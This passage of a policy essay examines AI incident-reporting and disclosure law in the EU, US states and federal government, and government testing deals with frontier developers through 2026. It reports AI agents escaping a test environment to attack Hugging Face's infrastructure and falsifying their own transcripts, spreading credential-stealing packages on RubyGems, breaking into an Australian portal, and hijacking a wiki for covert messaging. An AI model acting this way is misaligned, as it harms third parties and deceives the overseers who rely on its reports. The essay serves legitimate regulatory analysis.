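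A provider that breaks these rules, intentionally or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* extends this to companies that refuse information or access, or give misleading answers. Companies can't refuse on the grounds of trade secrecy, but the Act requires officials to keep the secrets confidential, as activeMind.legal's *Article 55* shows. This is close to the compromise that Kronman's argument about costly knowledge seemed to support.

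### The Code of Practice and later amendments

Terms such as "without undue delay" leave much unspecified. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The news site Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta announced that month that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

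A company that doesn't sign the EU's code of practice must still obey the AI Act and find another adequate way to show that it does. Signatories get clearer instructions. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives their reporting deadlines as five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. For serious disruption of critical infrastructure, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives two days. A provider that hasn't finished its internal investigation should still report the facts it has and record what is missing.

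The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but mostly changed other parts of it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes later deadlines for high-risk AI systems and some new prohibitions. The AI Office gained sole responsibility for many products whose maker also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The official text of Article 92 shows no amendment, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned.

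The Act's coverage is less clear for a model that stays inside the company. A provider can put a model on the market by building it into its own product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that an exception for purely internal processes doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. But a developer that uses a model only in its California offices can argue that it never put the model on the European market.

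Officials and legislators disagree about how the AI Act applies to models in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, argue that the current rules leave out research, testing and development. The official's reading would at least let the Commission enforce the rules after an escape. But the duty to evaluate a model would then start too late, because evaluation is most useful before the model gets out.

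The AI Office also needs enough staff to use its legal powers. It has about 125, which Benifei considers far too few. US export controls delayed its testing of Anthropic's Mythos by months, and a European fine does little to change what the US government allows a company to export.

### Did OpenAI have to report?

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, examine whether OpenAI had to tell the AI Office. Their article also appears on the website of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation. The answer depends on the definition of a "serious incident", which must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these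 outcomes:

1. a death or serious harm to someone's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

On a literal reading of the Act, OpenAI had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 AI agents took part and some of them falsified their own transcripts. The attack apparently injured nobody, EU law doesn't currently class Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently grave infringement of rights. The remaining category is harm to property, which in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

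The definition fits general-purpose models badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, and added the rules on general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code of Practice counts them too, and specifically includes breaches to which a model contributed. On this wider reading, OpenAI did have to report.

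The guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Bastians and Herbosch favour the wider reading because the duty exists so that regulators learn what they would otherwise not know. They are probably right about the purpose, but a company facing a fine could fairly reply that the legislature should have written a wider definition if it wanted one. This defence is weaker for OpenAI, which signed the Code.

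OpenAI might also have argued that the Act didn't cover the model mainly responsible, which it never meant to release. But its GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, and it released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Bastians and Herbosch think Sol's involvement could bring the incident within the Act. The report would then also have to describe the unreleased model, because the AI Office would learn little from an account that omitted the main attacker.

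OpenAI reported the attack. The AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The investigation also covers Anthropic, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

Other OpenAI incidents are harder to classify. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of computer code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed the company had filed no formal report.

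In June an OpenAI agent broke into a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics. The company took a month to tell the Australian government, wrote to a general public inbox, and later apologised. It hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office. A duty to report to that office under European law doesn't give Australia a right to be informed.

OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German wiki between 11 May and 2 July and used it to leave one another messages. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported this incident, but about eleven days earlier a Commission spokesman had confirmed on the record that a report had arrived. His statement is the better evidence, though he would not say when OpenAI had sent the report, so outsiders cannot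 judge whether it was late.

| Incident | Harm under the Act's own definition | Serious breach on the Commission's reading | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably none | Yes | Yes |
| RubyGems | None clearly shown | Arguable, as the facts are in dispute | No |
| Australian portal | None clearly shown | Arguable, if the Act covers the model | Unknown |
| German wiki | None clearly shown | Doubtful | Yes, date unknown |

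OpenAI reported the wiki incident, in which nobody has demonstrated measurable damage, but not the RubyGems incident. OpenAI may have interpreted the law narrowly, as Euractiv suspected, but its interpretation doesn't look consistent.

The Act's definition is based on damage, whereas a risk assessor mainly wants to know what the model did. If the same 700 agents had attacked a hospital's computers and a patient had died because doctors couldn't open her records, a report would clearly have been due, although the agents' abilities and disregard for limits would have been identical. Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to clarify that near misses count if they indicate a material increase in risk. This would help, but a company can report only what it notices, and it was outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring, who brought the incidents at RubyGems and the German wiki to light.

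### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

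State law exempts these summaries from public records requests. But LawAI points out that a company has to summarise only the assessments it decides to make, so it can limit what the state learns by looking less closely. Wagner found a similar incentive in the chemical industry.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But three of the four kinds of incident in the law require that physical harm has already occurred. The theft of a model's weights, for example, is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

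The Hugging Face attack comes closest to this last kind, since some agents falsified their transcripts. OpenAI could still have argued that the risk of catastrophe hadn't materially increased, and neither the company nor a regulator could easily show whether it had. LawAI adds that the main attacker may not have used enough computing power to count as a frontier model. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition.

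LawAI proposes requiring developers to report observable events, such as a model's escape from its controls or an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not they cause harm. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents. These changes would matter more than shortening a deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, because a deadline has no effect if the company never has to report. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents that covers losses of control.

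New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. It uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, and requires similar summaries of risk from internal use. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill legislators first passed. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

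These fines are tiny for a large developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, whereas the European maximum of 3% would cost it eleven days' revenue. Managers may still comply because they fear bad publicity or want to obey the law, but the fine itself gives them little reason to disclose something that might delay a product.

Illinois's law starts on the same date as New York's and sets the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its fines also match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. It adds an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that state officials can ask for the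 full audit report, while the public gets a summary. An auditor can check a company's account against its records, which officials in California can't do from a short summary.

| Level of cooperation | EU AI Act | SB 53, and from 2027 the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Binding requests under Article 91 | General investigative powers only |
| Reporting what is known | Documentation and serious incidents | Some incidents and summaries of internal-use assessments |
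| Giving access for tests | Official evaluations under Article 92 | No specific duty |
| Producing new evidence | Evaluations and adversarial tests under Article 55 | What the developer's own published framework promises |
| Delaying release | No general wait, but the Commission can intervene | No specific duty |

### Washington and London

No US federal statute requires frontier developers to help the government assess the risks of their models. The 2023 executive order that required some reports is no longer in force, and the testing framework that followed a 2026 executive order is voluntary. Other federal laws can require developers to disclose relevant information for other reasons. Anthropic, for instance, has had to disclose material risks to prospective investors since it decided to sell shares to the public, but those disclosures are meant to help them decide whether to buy the stock.

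In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the publication Transformer compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much cooperation they would make routine:

| Proposal | What developers would have to accept | Main limit |
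|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, and a possible block on a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval depends on a release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company, liability for some unintended actions by models, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Most measures start after 18 months |

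The MONITOR Act would give officials the most leverage just before a release, because a developer that withheld evidence could not sell the model. Officials would have less leverage over a model the developer never intends to sell. The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside the company, where they could learn about such models much earlier. These evaluators would also see more trade secrets and need continuing access to the premises, so the SAFE AI Act would raise the most constitutional questions.

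Britain relies on voluntary cooperation. No statute requires a developer to give the AI Security Institute a model, answer its questions or wait for its tests. The data protection and online safety regulators can demand information for their own purposes, but neither has a general mandate to assess frontier models. The House of Commons committee that failed to obtain METR's unredacted report has called for an AI Safety and Security Bill.

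### Trade secrets as property

Congress would have to adapt Europe's regulatory powers to fit the US Constitution, which limits what the government may take or search and what it may make companies say. The Fifth Amendment, which covers trade secrets, forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Pesticide makers had to give the EPA health and safety data before they could sell their products, and Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on producing such data. It objected when Congress let the EPA publish much of the data and use it to judge competitors' applications. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had taken that property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data:

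1. Before October 1972, the law promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it, and disclosing data from those years took nothing.
2. From then until the end of September 1978, the law did promise confidentiality for trade secrets, so the government would have to pay for breaking the promise.
3. After that, a new law stated in advance how the EPA could use and publish the data. A company that submitted it in return for permission to sell could not complain of a taking.

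A government may therefore require a company to provide health and safety information as a condition of sale, provided the company knows the terms and they are rationally related to a legitimate public interest. The pesticide law generally kept manufacturing processes secret while allowing the release of safety data. An AI law could similarly allow the release of information about a model's dangerous abilities while keeping the methods that produced them secret.

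In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), however, the Supreme Court refused to extend this reasoning to raisins. The government had required growers to set aside part of their crop, and the Court held that ordinary selling is not a special benefit that the government may grant on that condition. It said Monsanto's case was different because it concerned hazardous products and information about their hazards. A model that can attack a water supply is hazardous, as pesticides are, so Monsanto's case is the closer comparison. A developer would have a better argument if officials demanded research plans with no clear connection to danger.

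A confidential reporting requirement is much easier to defend in court than one that allows publication, because a trade secret can keep nearly all its commercial value when only an agency knows it. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them. The companies objected mainly to the threat of publication, since federal law already required them to report ingredients to health officials in confidence.

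If a statute guarantees absolute secrecy, an agency that later discovers a threat to water systems may have to either stay silent or issue a warning and owe the developer money. Legislators can avoid this by setting the terms for sharing warnings in advance.

When a developer uses a model only internally, the government may have no sale to attach a condition to. A law requiring reports on such models would have to rely less on the bargain in Monsanto's case and more on keeping the information confidential.

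### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies must still put many facts on labels and in advertisements. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services if the rule reasonably serves a purpose such as preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

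Risk reports often include opinions as well as facts. For example, "the model poses a catastrophic risk" is partly an opinion, while "the model found the flaw in two attempts out of ten" is a measurement. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report to the Attorney General how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Attorney General would then publish the reports. The court thought the law forced companies to take positions on contested political questions.

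A reporting requirement can raise First Amendment problems even if the reports are confidential. Another California law required online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content and to give those assessments to the Attorney General in confidence. The same court held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment too. It reasoned that confidentiality didn't exempt the requirement from the amendment, because the businesses still had to form and express opinions about other people's speech.

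An AI developer could cite this ruling to challenge a duty to write risk assessments. The argument seems weak for a report on whether a model can break into a water company's computer systems, because that report concerns a dangerous ability more than anyone's message. It is stronger for a report on whether a chatbot spreads political misinformation. A legislature that wants its law to survive a legal challenge should mainly require developers to report test results, incidents and safeguards, and should narrowly define any judgement they must give.

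Confidentiality still makes a demand for information easier to defend, because the company doesn't have to announce the government's preferred message to its customers. But judges may doubt that officials can keep the information confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state the names of major donors in confidence. The state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential donor forms on its website. Developers don't share those donors' fear of harassment, but an agency with a similar record would find it harder to defend a demand for their secrets.

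### Searches of business records

The Fourth Amendment protects companies from unreasonable searches, but it leaves agencies considerable room to demand information in writing. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission require salt producers to report whether they were obeying an earlier order. An agency can make such a demand if it has legal authority, describes what it wants clearly enough and asks for reasonably relevant information. The Court was willing to uphold the demand even if it came from "nothing more than official curiosity". This favours AI regulators, who often need information before they have evidence of a problem.

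Unannounced inspections are harder to justify legally. Los Angeles once let police examine hotels' guest registers on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that owners must first have a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker. The Court recognises exceptions for closely regulated industries, but in that case it named only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. Frontier AI has hardly any federal regulation, so it would not fit easily among them.

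Officials who want to examine a developer's logs would do best to send a specific written request and give the developer time to challenge it. Evaluators who work permanently inside the company would need its consent, a warrant procedure or a detailed law that persuaded courts to treat AI as a closely regulated industry. If a company consents only because it otherwise can't sell its products, a court might ask whether the access is reasonably connected to safety.

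The amendment mainly limits how officials obtain information, so whether the results later become public matters less here. A confidential search of every server could still be unreasonable, and a narrow demand for records could be lawful even if the agency later published some of them. Confidentiality rules still help the government defend against a separate claim that it has taken a trade secret.

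### Self-incrimination

A developer that reports an AI breakout may be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional unauthorised access to computers. Fischer and Presta think the need to prove intent makes it a poor fit for AI agents that act on their own, but LawAI sees a plausible case for applying it and wants prosecutors to try. A person who had broken into the same computers could refuse to answer questions under the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination.

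The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who holds company records must produce them even if they incriminate that employee, but prosecutors may not use the act of producing them as evidence against the employee personally. Under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), a company that has to answer written questions must find someone who can do so without incriminating himself. A developer therefore can't refuse a lawful demand for incident logs on the ground that they might incriminate it, whether the agency keeps the logs secret or publishes them.

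Engineers keep their own privilege against self-incrimination when officials question them as individuals. An engineer who switched off a safeguard before an attack could decline to explain why, even though a risk assessor may need that explanation. Prosecutors can compel her to testify by guaranteeing that they won't use her testimony, or evidence derived from it, against her.

Legislators could offer companies similar protection even though the Constitution doesn't require it. The EU's Code of Practice already provides that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that Europe could go further and shield companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation does. Such protection should cover only the report and leave victims free to sue, since a developer that could escape all responsibility by reporting would have less reason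 to prevent the next attack.

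## How AI developers and governments have cooperated since 2023

When American and British officials began asking frontier developers for help in 2023, neither country had a statute requiring the companies to give it, so the officials had to settle for promises.

### Promises in Washington and London

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about dangerous abilities with governments and with one another. The promises applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same subjects.

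None of these commitments gave officials a model to test. They were so loose that companies could hardly break them, which also made them hard to rely on. A company could meet them by hiring a few professors for two weeks and then deciding for itself how much of the result to share, and with whom.

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, governments and leading companies backed testing models before and after release. But in April 2024 Politico reported that Britain's new AI Safety Institute couldn't test most of the leading companies' models before their release.

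Whether anyone broke the promise depends on what it meant. "Early" access suggests access before release, while "priority" access could mean being among the first to get access afterwards. The Bletchley document on testing was a statement by the British chair and did not list models or dates. Sunak had announced the promise on the companies' behalf, apparently in broader terms than some of them understood. Relations improved later in 2024, when the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. By April 2026 the institute had agreements with both companies and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

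### The reports required in 2023

President Biden went further than promises on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for the sake of national defence. The text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to require continuing reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, potentially dangerous models of wide use. They had to report:

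1. training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
2. who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
3. the results of relevant safety tests, and what they had done in response.

Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, the third item included any tests the company had already run on a few subjects, including biological weapons, software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself. This was level 2 cooperation. Like section 8(e) of the chemicals law, it required no new tests.

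In other ways the order was well designed. A model counted as dangerous even if its safeguards stopped users from reaching the dangerous abilities, so a developer couldn't escape the duty by adding a filter. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At full theoretical speed, a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the main threshold in about 11.6 days. Officials could therefore learn who was able to train such a model before anyone had done so, which would have helped them work out whom to question.

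The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to compel these reports. The companies sent them in confidence, so outsiders can't judge how candid or useful they were. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The duty had lasted less than fifteen months, while Section 8(e), which Congress put into a statute, is nearly fifty years old.

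### The testing agreements

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda provided for access to major new models before and after release, which the 2023 commitments had not required. No law required the companies to sign, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the memoranda weren't legally binding. The Congressional Research Service adds that they didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

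These agreements continued after Trump rescinded the Biden order. On 5 May 2026 the renamed centre, CAISI, signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that they cover both testing before release and assessment afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first memoranda.

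The companies may not have acted out of goodwill alone. A day before the agreements, news reports said that the administration was considering a compulsory review of new models. Such agreements take more than a day to negotiate, so the reports can't have caused them, but the companies may well have already expected to be compelled.

The agreements also depended on an unstable office. Congress had never given CAISI permanent legal standing, and the administration had pushed out its previous director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job. Tom's Hardware relays a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic.

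### How Mythos changed American policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their defences first. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated the model the same month and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters reports that this drew interest from other governments.

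The Trump administration took office promising less regulation of AI. Mythos gave it a self-interested reason to examine new models early, because the software on government computers also has flaws. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it spent ten weeks that spring working with White House offices, the Treasury and Commerce departments, and the security agencies while they developed a policy.

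Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but refused to sign it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, recounts these events and calls the final order "a workable starting point".

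### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is in development.

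A classified test of ability has a clear advantage over Biden's count of arithmetic operations, because a developer can make a model more dangerous with cheap additional training that hardly changes the count. The policy journal Tech Policy Press makes this point but argues that neither kind of threshold is enough by itself, and that officials should also use dangerous-capability tests, incident reports and checks for later changes to the model. Secrecy is a disadvantage, because a company can calculate the number of operations in a training run in advance but can't check its own model against a secret threshold. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping people grow pathogens would not meet the threshold.

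Once a model qualifies, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", though journalists often describe the period as 30 days before public release. If a company lets partners use a model for six weeks before selling it, officials could start using it about ten weeks before the public. The order requires suitable protection for the developer's secrets. But under its closing provisions, it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to sue under some other law.

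The government and the developer also choose the trusted partners together. This goes beyond risk assessment because their choice determines who gets a powerful tool first. Involving officials makes sense because they may know which hospitals and water companies most need a head start on repairs, but it also gives them a valuable favour to hand out.

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any power to create a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. Just Security, a law and policy forum, observes that the president would have needed a statute to create one lawfully, and that the order cites none. The disclaimer limits only how officials may read section 3. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws, including export control.

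The Congressional Research Service worried mainly that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out. It also warned that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers, but a different problem appeared first.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable's safeguards and had not found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

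Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Export controls generally let the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shows it to a foreign national in the United States. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

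The letter did not explain the danger. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, as saying that such information helps defenders far more than attackers.

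Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it used in its tests, so the government could repeat them. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A statement from CAISI itself would be better evidence than Anthropic's account.

Most of the government's account comes from unnamed officials. One told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to Axios, the administration wanted the model locked down for perhaps a few weeks while national security agencies strengthened their own systems. In its statement that evening, Anthropic mentioned no such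 request and called the affair a misunderstanding.

If the officials are right, Anthropic had cooperated fully with testing but balked at delay. Their reason for wanting a delay was proper, because somebody was going to use the time to make people safer. But keeping Fable off the market would gain the agencies little if attackers could already get the same help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Officials seem to have feared that the trick would go further and turn Fable into Mythos, and on 12 June they could not have ruled that out. A halt of a few days while CAISI checked would have been easy to defend, but the halt lasted nearly three weeks, which is much harder to defend on the evidence that has come out.

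### What Anthropic gave

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave three reasons in his letter, according to the German broadcaster DW: Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that he could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a passage in which he referred to "diversion risks", the usual export-control term for the risk of goods reaching the wrong hands. On social media he wrote that the two weeks' work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

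Anthropic published its own list of commitments. It promised the government:

1. expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers;
2. quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
3. dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for joint research;
4. work towards a shared voluntary standard for the whole industry.

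The list covers the first four levels of cooperation. The third item is unusually generous because computing power is developers' scarcest resource. The threat does not fully explain this cooperation. Anthropic says that the list combines new proposals with work it was already doing, and the company had been giving American testers access for nearly two years.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If the technique was as harmless as Anthropic's tests indicate, customers now get more refusals for very little extra safety.

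Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed scale for jailbreaks, and has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, but the companies it will be used to judge shouldn't be the only ones to write it.

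### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, the company released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* attributes the limited release to a government request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected to need official approval for each customer or to be limited to about 20 partners.

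OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Altman called it "bad news". According to The Information, he had told staff that a staged release was the best way to make the model widely available as soon as possible.

On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day, after a delay of about two weeks. OpenAI said that it would keep testing with its partners during the delay, but officials have not published what they learned or which systems were repaired, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay was justified. The model went on sale while its agents were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. A review that concentrates on who may use a model outside the company is poorly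 suited to detecting what the model is doing internally.

By this time Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted clearer rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they were pressing the administration to write down a review process instead of deciding case by case. Anthropic had gone further on 12 June, when it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent and fair statute. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation. The companies wanted to know what would get a model pulled. This was a simpler motive than the one big companies sometimes have for favouring regulation, which is that it burdens smaller rivals.

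### A framework that nobody outside can read

They could have learned this from the framework that the June order called for. In early August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework was ready and that the White House would meet with industry that Tuesday to discuss it. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

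Companies seem to use the review process. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". But CBS News notes that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results, or even say whether a company took part. The government has therefore created another case of Dye's problem, because an outsider can't tell whether a silent developer declined the review, passed it or failed it.

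There is a good reason to classify the hacking test. If its questions were public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses officials fear most. But this doesn't explain why the public can't know how long a review takes, who makes the decision, whether a company can appeal, and what happens to one that declines. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) also asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

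### Allies wait their turn

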